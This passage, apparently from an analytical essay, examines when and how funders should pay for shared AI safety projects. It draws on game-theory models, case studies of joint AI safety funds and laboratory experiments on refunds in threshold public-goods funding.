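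The deepest disagreement is about when money can still change the outcome. A commenter on the reply quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, as arguing that by the time the savings are spent, humanity will either have already lost control or be succeeding with plenty of money available. Carol N thinks MacAskill reaches a different answer because he expects the futures in which humanity survives to differ enormously in quality. Someone with that view may value steering towards the best of those futures more than preventing extinction, and may have more influence later. Forethought's second podcast on the subject, *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), accordingly covers challenges beyond AI takeover and ways of spending money after AI has far surpassed humans.

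The argument for saving is therefore weak for most shared safety goods. A facility that tests models for dangerous abilities is useful before and during a period of rapid progress, and it needs time to hire staff and gain the companies' trust. A donor could accept all of MacAskill and Davidson's views on investment returns and still pay for the facility now.

#### Why small donors have less reason to save

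MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, likely because a very large donor runs out of excellent grants. Spending 5% of $20bn by the end of 2029 comes to about $300m a year, roughly what MacAskill thinks good opportunities can absorb. A donor with $2m can put all of it into the best opportunities without exhausting them. Small donors may also earn less by waiting, because the specialist AI funds with the highest returns are hard to join without great wealth. A foundation asked for $2m towards a $50m facility therefore can't justify delay with an argument about billionaires.

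#### Spreading the money over uncertain dates

Dickens proposes a compromise for a donor who doesn't know when advanced AI will make their money irrelevant. If it will happen in five years, he would give 20% of the starting wealth each year, and if it will happen in ten, 10%. If the two dates are equally likely, he would put half the money on each schedule, giving 15% a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. When he models a full range of possible dates with a median of seven years, giving starts at around 20% a year and then declines.

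A large donor would give about 9–15% a year until the end of 2029 on Manifund's figures, and about 1.5% on MacAskill's. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, presents an earlier and more elaborate model. Its intermediate case gave an average of about 12% a year, when the community it studied was spending about 3%.

Dickens's 20% can't settle the dispute, because he assumes that a donor who knew the date would give equal amounts every year. He assumes this because early gifts have more time to compound, while later ones benefit from better information, and he is unsure which matters more. He also leaves out investment returns and what other donors will give, the two things Forethought and Manifund disagree about most. His model is more useful as a check on a funder that says it expects transformative AI within a decade but gives away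 only 2% of its money a year.

### Waiting for money from AI companies

Kaufman argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025) that the approaching wealth of Anthropic's staff was a reason to give sooner. Suppose other people will give a charity $1m this year and $10m next year, and a donor with $200,000 can give it all now or half each year. The second $100,000 would add 9% to the charity's funding if given this year, but only 1% if given next year. Kaufman thought the argument was especially strong for gifts that prepare an organisation to use more money later. He said he might be wrong because Anthropic could fail, its shares could take a long time to reach the market, or its staff could prefer other causes.

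Anthropic has since listed its shares, about seven months earlier than forecast by the prediction market Kaufman cited. It raised a record $81.3bn on 18 November 2026 at $83 a share, as Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The price valued the company at about $1.5tn, five times the figure Kaufman had used. His third doubt remains, because staff have not said how much they will give to AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes charities in global health and animal welfare preparing for the same money.

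| Source | Approximate value | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74bn | The company has announced no timetable |
| Shares pledged by employees | $23bn, before the company's matching shares | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Pledges by the seven founders | $112bn | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

These values are based on share prices between $83 and $95, and the founders can revoke their pledges. A little money could move straight away, because staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Much of the rest may take longer than the table suggests. Some employees will put their shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to a charity.

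The prospect of this wealth can also make existing funders delay. If the five funders of the $50m facility pay now, each gains $6m. If they wait six months for newly rich donors, the facility loses an eighth of its four-year life, and its value to each funder falls from $16m to $14m. Each funder then gains $14m if the newcomers pay for everything, or $4m if the five still have to split the bill. Each funder therefore does better by waiting if the chance that the newcomers pay exceeds 20%. But the delay reduces the facility's total value to the five by $10m, whoever pays.

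A fundraiser can weaken this motive by finding out whether the newcomers are realistic donors. A facility that tests Anthropic's models may have to refuse large gifts from Anthropic shareholders. A commenter on the forum post *The funding conversation we left unfinished* suggested that organisations cap the share of their budget that comes from people with large stakes in AI companies, and that some accept no major gifts from them. If the facility adopts and publishes such a rule, current funders have less reason to wait for spring.

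If the newcomers could legitimately pay, existing funders can still help by funding the months before they arrive. A grant of $2m for design work and the first few staff would let the facility open sooner once the larger sums came in. Some established funders are already speeding up in response to the expected growth. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that the funder might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster.

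### Four questions for a funder that wants to wait

A funder can check its reasons for waiting by writing down what it expects to learn, by when and from whom, and what the project will lose in the meantime. The table applies these questions to the $50m facility with a useful life of four years.

| Reason for waiting | What will the funder learn, and when? | From whom? | What is lost? | Is the wait justified? |
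|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers are reviewing the design | Whether the facility can run the largest models, in three months | Engineers already at work | 6% of the value | Yes, if a bad review would stop the grant |
| The funder wants to see a working example first | Nothing until somebody funds a pilot | A funder that has not come forward | 25% a year | No, but helping to pay for a pilot would be |
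| AI company staff will soon start giving | Whether they will pay, from about May 2027 | Donors who have promised nothing | About 12% | Not if the existing funders could pay now |
| Money will do more good after 2030 | How much AI labour can do, at no fixed date | Nobody in particular | All of it | Not as a delay, because it amounts to refusing this project |

The earlier formula can turn these answers into a deadline. Suppose the funder waiting for the engineers thinks there is an 80% chance that the design is sound. Its share costs $10m and a working facility is worth $16m to it, so waiting is justified if the delay loses no more than 16% of that value. That is about seven and a half months of the facility's four-year life, well over the three months that a review would take.

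The funder should also write down which findings would lead it to pay and which to refuse. If it would pay whatever the review finds, waiting for the review has no option value and the funder should pay now. A fundraiser can ask for these answers at the first meeting and offer to get the information sooner, for example by paying for a faster review. If the review comes back favourable and the funder then asks for another three months without naming anything new it hopes to learn, the design was probably not the reason for the delay.

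## Reading the record of joint AI safety funds

A fundraiser can ask a funder privately why it is waiting. Outsiders must rely on announcements, which give sums and dates but seldom describe what happened beforehand, so their conclusions are interpretations of individual cases. The dates can sometimes rule out an explanation but rarely prove one. No study appears to have measured how long AI safety funders delay or examined why.

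The causes of delay are easier to tell apart if we know whether one party could have paid alone, whether the organisers named a total they had to reach, and whether anyone was waiting for news.

| Case | Money and status | Could one party have paid alone? | Published minimum total | What the parties were waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund (October 2023) | $12m, of which at least $9.2m awarded | Yes | None | Selection of projects |
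| Alignment Project (July 2025) | £15m at launch, now over £27m, partly awarded | Yes, the UK government | None | Nothing visible |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned for late 2026 or early 2027) | No public budget | One company could afford it, but rivals might not trust the result | None | Federal backing |
| AI Biosecurity Lab (October 2026) | £100m of public money and up to £200m in credits and services, all promised | Only the cash part | None | Nothing visible |
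| Nvidia's pledge (October 2026) | $250m of computing over five years, promised | Yes, and one did | None | Terms with cloud companies |
| International oversight body (September 2026) | No money promised | One country could pay the staff but not supply the authority | None | Agreement to create it |

The fourth column matters most to a fundraiser, because funders can't tell whether their contributions are pivotal without knowing how much a project needs to go ahead.

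### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund supports independent research on the risks of the most advanced AI models. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit backed by the largest AI developers. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page dates the fund to October 2023 and lists eight supporters. Four are companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), and four are philanthropic (Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, and the investor Jaan Tallinn).

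The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* puts the fund at $12m. A first round, which began in April 2024, gave $4m to 12 recipients. A second gave just over $5.2m to 11 recipients in November 2025. That leaves at most $2.8m, before any running costs. The forum plans to spend the remainder on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. The forum's page on the fund mentions no new contributions.

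The supporters had put up the money by the end of 2023, so the delay was in spending it. The fund asked for second-round proposals in late 2024 and made the awards about a year later. If the research has a useful life of four years, that delay loses about as much value as cancelling $1.3m of the $5.2m in grants. A matching offer or a refund for disappointed donors would not have prevented any of that loss.

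A war of attrition could explain why the fund wasn't refilled, since Google or Microsoft could easily pay $12m. But unlike the $50m testing facility, a research fund has no minimum size. The fund's 23 grants averaged $400,000, so another $400,000 would pay for roughly one more, whatever anyone else gave.

In a fund like this, free-riding leads to small contributions more than late ones. Suppose a $400,000 project is worth $100,000 to each of the eight supporters. It is worth $800,000 to them together, but any supporter who paid for it alone would lose $300,000. No supporter gains by waiting, and learning that another was about to give would not change its decision. From outside, this looks like a standoff, because no money arrives in either case.

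The supporters may also have put their money elsewhere. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences, half of the fund's supporters, also back the UK's Alignment Project. A funder that has moved to a different fund for the same kind of research isn't delaying, so anyone judging a stalled round should check what else its past contributors have funded since.

### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15m. OpenAI joined in February 2026 with about £5.6m, around the time the institute announced its first grants. The total has since passed £27m.

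The government could have paid for the whole project. In October 2026 it announced an extra £120m for the institute, more than four times the project's size. The co-funders therefore made the fund larger, but it would have existed without any one of them.

Funders kept joining after others had paid, which makes sense for a fund with no minimum size, since each new contribution pays for more research. In a standoff over a single-payer good, by contrast, funders stop offering money once somebody else has paid. Newcomers also did not need their own staff to find and review proposals, because the institute had already set up a grant programme. Companies may also find it easier to give to a fund run by a government body than to one that a competitor controls.

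It is harder to tell from the dates why OpenAI joined seven months after the launch, because the list of funders would look the same under several explanations. OpenAI may have wanted to see whether the project attracted good applicants, which would be a reasonable use of the option value of waiting. It may have needed that long to approve the money, or nobody may have asked it sooner.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

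In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves. He wrote that the new organisation's funding "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry", partly because large-scale testing takes so much computing power. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes the proposal and reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. The three companies had already discussed a standards body in private, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

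The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies then decided to go ahead without the government, and hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The launch date and the account of the draft order come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, so they are less certain than the parts OpenAI has confirmed.

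李's longer account of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that the order stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed new AI rules. The White House then told the three companies, which had been waiting for the government to act, to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

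By waiting, the companies could learn whether the body would have federal backing. That would affect what it could do, since a private organisation may struggle to make a company delay a release, and the body's enforcement powers are still undefined. But the White House had set no date for a decision, and once it told the companies to go first, they had little to gain by waiting longer. They seem to have changed course within about two months of Hassabis's proposal, which is quick for a new institution.

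Cost doesn't seem to have delayed the authority. 李 lists possible leaders and functions for it but gives no budget. Any of the three companies could probably pay for it, but competitors would have little reason to trust a standards body with a single corporate backer. In that sense the authority is a threshold good that requires enough of the leading developers to take part, however much money one of them is willing to spend.

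The organisers have discussed standards for outside testing, incident reporting and auditor certification, but still disagree about whether the authority should run tests itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, though some members of the working group think it has too few resources to test the most advanced models. An authority that runs its own tests would need far more computing power than one that only writes standards, so the companies can't agree on a budget until they settle this.

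They also have to decide who belongs. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though the standards could cover them later. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. A company like Cohere that is missing from a list of contributors could look like a free-rider, but it may object to the rules or not have been invited to help write them.

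The three founders seem to have been competing to shape the rules more than waiting for each other to contribute. A fundraiser for such a body may find it harder to persuade latecomers that the rules are fair than to recruit the first few funders.

### Credits and computing in place of cash

On 24 October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out a package of AI spending that included the £120m for the AI Security Institute and £165m for biosecurity. Of the biosecurity money, £65m is for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, and £100m is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect outbreaks sooner and speed up work on vaccines.

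OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab up to £200m more. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will provide £100m in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide "up to" £100m in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British biology company, will also contribute expertise and tools, with no stated value. None of the £200m is cash, as Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*. The lab can therefore spend only £100m of the headline £300m on salaries and equipment.

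Ten days earlier, the chipmaker Nvidia had promised $250m of computing for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that act with some independence. According to Times of Oman's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026), the company will provide $50m a year for five years. Most of it will go to the wider research community, and some to Imperial College London and to projects led by Oxford and University College London. At its stated value, one year of this pledge is worth more than four times the whole AI Safety Fund.

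Companies have reasons to offer their own products sooner than they would offer cash. A credit usually costs the giver less than its face value. If supplying £100m of credits would cost a company £40m, and the lab uses only half of them, the company gives up £20m. Researchers who build their tools on a company's models or chips may also become its customers. Only the giver gets these benefits, so it has less reason to wait for somebody else to contribute.

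Access to a company's own models also has no substitute, whereas one funder's money can replace another's. If the Biosecurity Lab wants to use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, neither company can rely on the other to contribute in its place. This may be part of the reason both companies appeared in the first announcement, although the government could also have waited to announce until both had agreed.

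Nvidia's case shows that delay can begin after a funder makes a pledge. The reported terms don't depend on anyone else's contribution, so the pledge didn't have to wait for other funders. But British cloud companies will supply the computing, and researchers can't use it until those contracts are in place. The companies' names and terms were still unsettled when EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) appeared a day after the pledge.

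Nvidia's pledge also shows that a funder's public views can be a poor guide to its interest in funding AI safety. In September, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the prediction that AI could destroy humanity "is not grounded on science". A month later, his company made one of the largest commitments to AI safety research to date. A fundraiser can make a narrower case to such a company, such as that businesses need to trust AI agents before they buy them.

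Donated computing also changes how many funders a threshold good needs. Suppose $20m of the $50m testing facility's budget is for computing, and a cloud company offers $30m in credits. The facility can use only $20m of them, so it still needs $30m in cash. Each of the five funders values the facility at $16m, so two of them could now cover the gap, instead of four. The project is less likely to fail, but up to three funders can now free-ride, so each has more reason to hope that the others will pay. A fundraiser who counted the credits at face value would set the cash target at $20m, which is $10m too low.

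### Governments and an international body

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of advanced AI models before release. They also asked UN members to consider creating an international body to set standards and check that countries and companies follow them. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Spain. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

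The statement's signatories ask governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that every region has access to trusted testing. These things would cost money, but none of the requests Stanciuc describes includes a promise to pay. Nobody has yet asked the signatories for a contribution, so this is not free-riding. Before that could happen, UN members would at least have to decide to create the body and then agree on how to divide its costs.

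The main obstacle is probably a lack of permission, rather than money, to inspect companies in the United States and China, where the leading developers are based. Only those two governments can grant it, and both are missing from the signatories. Any of the larger signatories could pay for a small technical staff by itself. Some countries may also be waiting to see what the UK does, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency.

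A month after declining to sign, the UK announced the £120m for its own institute, to pay for testing new AI systems and developing technical standards. Other governments can use what the institute publishes. The UK has been willing to fund work on testing methods on its own, perhaps because it also gains staff, influence and early knowledge of what new models can do. The shared international body, which needs many governments to agree, has no budget.

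### How much antitrust law explains

Companies sometimes cite competition law as a reason for caution about joint safety work. US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing on prices or agreeing to restrict what they supply, and an agreement to release AI models more slowly might count as such a restriction. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of making such an agreement, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

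AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

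This dispute is about limits on development, not joint funding of research or a testing facility. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests, and he sets out four existing routes that offer some protection. US law has treated joint research fairly leniently since the 1980s. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture can limit their liability to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages.

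The history of joint AI safety work supports Miller. Four competing companies put money into the AI Safety Fund in 2023 without an antitrust exemption. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a bipartisan Senate bill from July 2026 that would give that kind of sharing a narrow exemption, but the companies had already started without one. Antitrust law is therefore a weak explanation for why the AI Safety Fund has not been refilled.

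Antitrust law is a better explanation for delay at the Standards Authority. A body that sets conditions for releasing a model, or decides which auditors are acceptable, could shut out a smaller competitor, and Gomez has already made that accusation. Even here, the law seems to have made the companies careful more than it stopped them. Three days after news of the lawsuit, The Information reported that they were going ahead. Lawyers still disagree about where the legal boundary lies, and in November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law is enough when competitors coordinate the release of new capabilities.

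A fundraiser can test whether a company's legal worry is the real obstacle by offering an arrangement that avoids that worry. The company would give money to an independent organisation, learn nothing about its competitors' plans and have no vote on anyone's release dates. If antitrust was its only worry, the company should then be willing to discuss an amount. A promise that depends on what rivals pay needs closer legal advice, because it links competitors' decisions.

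### Slow set-up and projects ready for money

The AI Safety Fund's second round gives some evidence that a lack of good projects was not what slowed the fund. The round drew more than 100 proposals for 11 awards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. If the average applicant asked for as much as the average winner received, the requests totaled about $47m, nine times what the fund gave out.

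The fund had a choice of projects, and the forum describes the proposals as competitive, so a shortage of applicants can't explain why the round took a year. The field still might not have been able to use $47m well, since some of the rejected proposals may have been weak and others may have found money elsewhere.

A change of manager may explain part of the delay. The Meridian Institute ran the fund for its supporters at first, and using an existing organisation probably helped the fund start its first round within six months. In June 2025, during the second round, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the forum took over. The awards came five months later. The handover can't explain the whole year, because the fund had asked for proposals more than six months before the announcement, and reviewing over 100 technical proposals takes time. Contributors to a pooled fund should still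 ask in advance who will run it if the host closes.

The new UK commitments are at an earlier stage. The Biosecurity Lab, which will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, has yet to recruit most of the people who would use its £200m of computing and model credits. Here a shortage of ready projects is a more plausible cause of future delay, because the lab can't use the credits until it has scientists with experiments to run. If the credits expire or the models change before then, the lab may never receive the full amount. The government could reduce that risk by asking the companies to let unused credits carry over from year to year.

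Shortening delays of this sort takes reviewers, contracts and a host organisation. More pledges would not help, and might lengthen the delays by giving a small staff more money to allocate. The Standards Authority has a different problem, because its founders still need to agree on what it will do. Offering them a bonus for paying by March might bring in three contributions, each intended for a different kind of organisation.

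### What it would take to measure delay

Announced funding rounds are a biased sample, because most projects that never find money are never announced. Only two of the six cases had no money attached, and both were prominent enough to make the news before anyone had paid. A fair measurement would need to include projects from when they first asked for money, even those that later gave up.

For each project, the record would also need the dates of the first request, each funder's first answer, the signed agreement, the first payment and the start of work. A long gap between the request and the answer could mean a standoff between funders, a search for information or a queue of unread proposals. A long gap between the signature and the payment suggests a delay in contracts or administration. For the AI Safety Fund, only the dates of the launch, the calls for proposals and the awards are public,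 so outsiders can't tell how long its eight supporters took to agree in 2023, or whether any of them has since turned down a request for more money. Large grantmakers already have most of these dates and could publish them with the names removed.

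## Setting the target and the refund

The AI Safety Fund, the Alignment Project and the planned Standards Authority have never published a minimum amount they need to raise. In an *assurance contract*, the organiser sets that minimum as a target, names a closing date, and lets each funder pledge as much as it likes. If the pledges reach the target, the organiser takes the money and the project goes ahead. If they fall short, nobody pays, and the organiser returns anything it has already collected. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way.

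### What a refund changes

In the earlier example of the $50m testing facility, five funders each value the facility at $16m and would each pay $10m. Without a refund, a funder that pays gains $6m if the other four also pay, and loses its $10m if any of them drops out. If the chance that all four pay is p, the funder's expected gain in millions of dollars is 16p − 10, which is positive only when p is above 62.5%. If the four decide independently and are equally likely to pay, each must be more than about 89% likely to do so.

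With a refund, failure costs the funder nothing and its expected gain is 6p. Any chance of success is then enough.

Real refunds are slightly less generous than this, because a funder that sets aside $10m for six months can't use it for anything else. At an annual discount rate of 5%, that costs about $250,000, so the pledge is worth making only if the round has at least a 4% chance of success, which is still far below 62.5%. A fundraiser can therefore offer a refund to test what is holding a funder back. If the funder still hesitates, doubt about the other contributors is probably not the main reason.

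### What a refund leaves unsolved

With a refund, a funder that pledges $10m alone loses nothing but still gets no facility, so "nobody pledges" remains an equilibrium. Paying pledgers a bonus when a round fails is one way to remove that equilibrium.

A round can also get stuck much closer to the target. If each funder pledges $8m, the total is $40m, and any one of them would have to raise its pledge to $18m to close the gap. That is more than the facility is worth to it, so no funder raises its pledge. If each pledges $9m, the gap is only $5m, and a funder that raises its pledge to $14m still comes out $2m ahead. With equal pledges totalling more than $42.5m, any of the five would rather close the gap than see the round fail, although each would prefer that another did it.

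The refund also doesn't determine how much each funder pays. Any split of the $50m in which nobody pays more than $16m is an equilibrium. Three funders could pay $16m each and a fourth $2m, and the fifth would pay nothing and still gain $16m. Since a low pledge carries no risk while the round is open, a refund may encourage funders to start low and see what the others do.

Nor does a refund stop free-riding. A funder that expects the other four to cover the cost still does best by pledging nothing.

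In a 1986 experiment, Robyn Dawes and colleagues separated the fear of wasting money from the temptation to free-ride. Seven people each had $5, which they could keep or give away, and everyone received $10 if enough of them gave. When the group needed five givers, 64% gave without a refund and 65% with one. When the rules instead ensured that people who kept their money ended up no better off than those who gave, 93% gave. With a target of three givers, the figures were 51%, 61% and 86%. In this game, at least, the temptation to free-ride reduced giving more than the fear of wasting money did.

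### Why theory predicts that refunds will work

In *Provision of Public Goods*, Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) considered a group deciding whether to pay for a streetlight, with a refund if contributions fell short. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the group always gets the streetlight if it is worth more to them than it costs.

More exactly, they showed that the possible results of this game are the same as its *core*, the set of outcomes that no subgroup could improve on by leaving with its own money. For the testing facility, this means the funders pay exactly $50m in total and nobody pays more than $16m. The very unequal split above is also in the core, so the theorem guarantees an efficient result but not a fair one.

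Bagnoli and Lipman need a stricter definition of equilibrium to rule out the outcome in which nobody pledges. Their *undominated perfect equilibrium* adds two requirements. First, funders don't make a pledge that another pledge would match or beat in every situation, which rules out pledging more than the good is worth to them. Second, each funder's choice must still make sense if there is a tiny chance that the others will do something unexpected.

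For example, if two funders each value the $50m facility at $30m, neither will pledge more than $30m, so the round is certain to fail if either pledges less than $20m. A funder who pledges $25m loses nothing if the round fails and gains $5m if the other pledges $25m or more. Pledging nothing is therefore a mistake as long as there is some chance that the other will pledge that much. Once both funders pledge more than $20m, either would gain by closing any remaining gap.

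This argument is fragile because it assumes that a funder loses nothing if its pledge fails. A funder that expects to lose $250,000 by setting money aside, or a week of staff time reviewing the proposal, won't pledge for a one-in-a-thousand chance that the others change their minds.

The theorem also assumes that everyone knows what the good is worth to everyone else. Bagnoli and Lipman warn that the group may raise too little if contributors lack this knowledge, because each will weigh a smaller pledge against a lower chance of success. Small uncertainties should matter little for a single good, but AI funders seldom know one another's valuations even roughly.

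### Refunds in the laboratory

*Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions* (Cadsby and Maynes, 1999) reports on 45 sessions with ten students in each. In every round, each student received ten tokens and privately decided how many to give. If the group reached its target of 25, 50 or 75 tokens, every member received a reward. Most sessions lasted 25 rounds.

The table covers sessions with a target of 50 in which students could give any amount. At each reward level, the figure without a refund is an average of two or three sessions, but the figure with a refund comes from only one, so small differences mean little.

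| Group's total reward, as a multiple of the target | Average tokens given, no refund | Average tokens given, refund | Rounds reaching the target, no refund | Rounds reaching the target, refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11 | 47 | 0% | 28% |
| 2.2 | 32 | 45 | 12% | 20% |
| 4 | 39 | 49 | 20% | 44% |
| 6 | 38 | 50 | 24% | 60% |

The testing facility is worth 1.6 times its cost to the five funders, so the top row is the closest match. Without a refund, the groups in that row were giving almost nothing by the end. The group with a refund kept giving close to 50 tokens but usually fell just short. Cadsby and Maynes think some people with a refund still tried to get away with giving a little less, but the others kept contributing because they no longer feared losing their tokens.

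The refund mattered more when the target was high. It raised giving in the last five rounds by about 24 tokens when the target was 50 and by about 60 when it was 75, but had no reliable effect when it was 25. Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker had earlier tested targets of 108, 216 and 248 tokens in groups of four. Cadsby and Maynes report that a refund dramatically improved results at the two higher targets, especially the highest. In that experiment the rewards rose with the target, so it was hard to tell whether the higher target or the higher rewards made the refund more effective. Cadsby and Maynes varied the two separately and found that both mattered.

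Croson and Marks (2000), in *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods*, call the ratio in the table's first column the *step return*. They did a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, then ran their own with low, medium and high step returns. People gave more when the step return was higher. A fundraiser may therefore gain as much from cutting the facility's cost, or making it more useful to each funder, as from improving the contract's terms.

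How much a refund helps also depends on contributors' budgets. Alberti, Cartwright and Cartwright (2021), in *Predicting Efficiency in Threshold Public Good Games*, analysed games in which groups of five tried to raise 125 tokens. Groups with only 1.2 times that amount to spend succeeded in 61% of rounds with a refund and 16% without. For groups with 2.2 or 2.8 times the target, a refund raised the success rate by only four or five percentage points. Their model suggests that a refund stops making much difference once budgets reach around 1.6 times the target, though they don't treat that figure as exact. Cadsby and Maynes, however, found that a refund helped groups with twice the target to spend.

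Coefficient Giving and the largest AI companies have budgets many times larger than $50m, so these results suggest that a refund alone might have little effect on them. But the person who decides may control a much smaller amount. A programme officer with $12m left for the year, who would have to explain a wasted $10m, is in much the same position as a student with a small endowment.

Most of these experiments gave the same people 25 attempts, while a facility may get only one funding round. Field studies have tested single appeals, but with ordinary donors rather than large funders. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, asked 3,000 households to support a university campaign and found that a refund increased contributions. *Impact of Rebates and Refunds on Contributions to Threshold Public Goods* (2016) reports on an appeal by an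 Australian charity. When the charity started with no money in hand, offering refunds, along with rebates of any excess, increased both the number of donors and the average gift. A household that gives $50 can hardly expect its gift to decide whether the target is met, so refunds may matter more to a funder considering a $10m contribution.

AI funders can also watch contributions come in before deciding, unlike participants who must all choose at once. *Simultaneous versus sequential public good provision and the role of refunds* (Gronberg, Coats and Grosskopf, 2009) found that groups did better under the same refund rule when people gave one after another. An organiser can get some of this benefit by telling every funder the current total.

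### How far failed campaigns fall short

Kickstarter projects usually either reach their targets or miss them by a long way. *The dynamics of crowdfunding* (Ethan Mollick, 2014) examined about 48,500 projects and found that those that failed raised an average of 10% of their goal. Only 3% of the failed projects raised even half of it. Successful projects tended to finish just above their goal.

Coordination failure may explain why some Kickstarter projects fail. If potential backers see little money coming in, they expect the project to fail and don't pledge. But many of the failed projects may simply have been unattractive. Most Kickstarter backers are also buying a product or another reward, unlike the funders of a shared good.

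A laboratory experiment in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) addresses the first of these doubts. Groups of ten people had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for each project. Everyone could see the running total, and every project was worth well over 300 to the group. With an ordinary refund and no bonus, campaigns that started slowly still failed, typically by a large margin, and late pledges did not make up for the poor first half.

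The amount pledged when a round stalls therefore helps to explain the delay. If the facility has $5m in pledges, funders probably doubt that it will ever reach $50m, and a large early commitment would help more than further discussion of shares. If it has $45m, they have good reason to expect it to reach the target and are more likely to be arguing over who pays the rest. The organiser should then propose a split, or ask the funder with the most to gain to close the gap.

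### Choosing the target

The target should be the smallest amount that pays for a working facility. If the organiser sets it at $40m when the facility costs $50m, the round can succeed and leave the funders with neither a working facility nor a right to a refund.

A high target can prevent free-riding, so an organiser might set it too high. In the table, the $30m target is the cash needed if a cloud company donates $20m of usable computing, and the $65m target includes a reserve that is worth nothing to the funders. The facility is still worth $16m to each of the five funders.

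| Target | Equal share | Each funder's gain | Fewest funders who could cover it | Chance of success needed without a refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30m | $6m | $10m | 2 | 37.5% |
| $50m | $10m | $6m | 4 | 62.5% |
| $65m | $13m | $3m | 5 | 81% |

At a target of $65m, no funder can free-ride, because the other four would pay at most $64m. But a single refusal now ends the project, and each funder has only $3m to gain. The step return has fallen to 1.2. When Cadsby and Maynes gave two groups a refund and a step return of 1.3, one group reached the target in only two of its 25 rounds and the other in only three.

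Funders are also unlikely to believe an inflated target. If they have seen the budget, they will expect the organiser to go ahead with $50m, and each can hold back some of its money without putting the facility at risk. The same problem arises with an honest target if pledges reach only $48m and the organiser seems unwilling to return them. An independent body should therefore hold the pledges and refund them automatically if the target is missed.

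*No Refund, No Problem* (Jacobson and Spraggon, 2025) gives some support for the second point. In its experiment, contributions did some good even below the target and more once the group reached it. Automatic refunds raised giving slightly compared with no refunds, while optional refunds, chosen after the group missed the target, did relatively poorly.

#### Fallback plans

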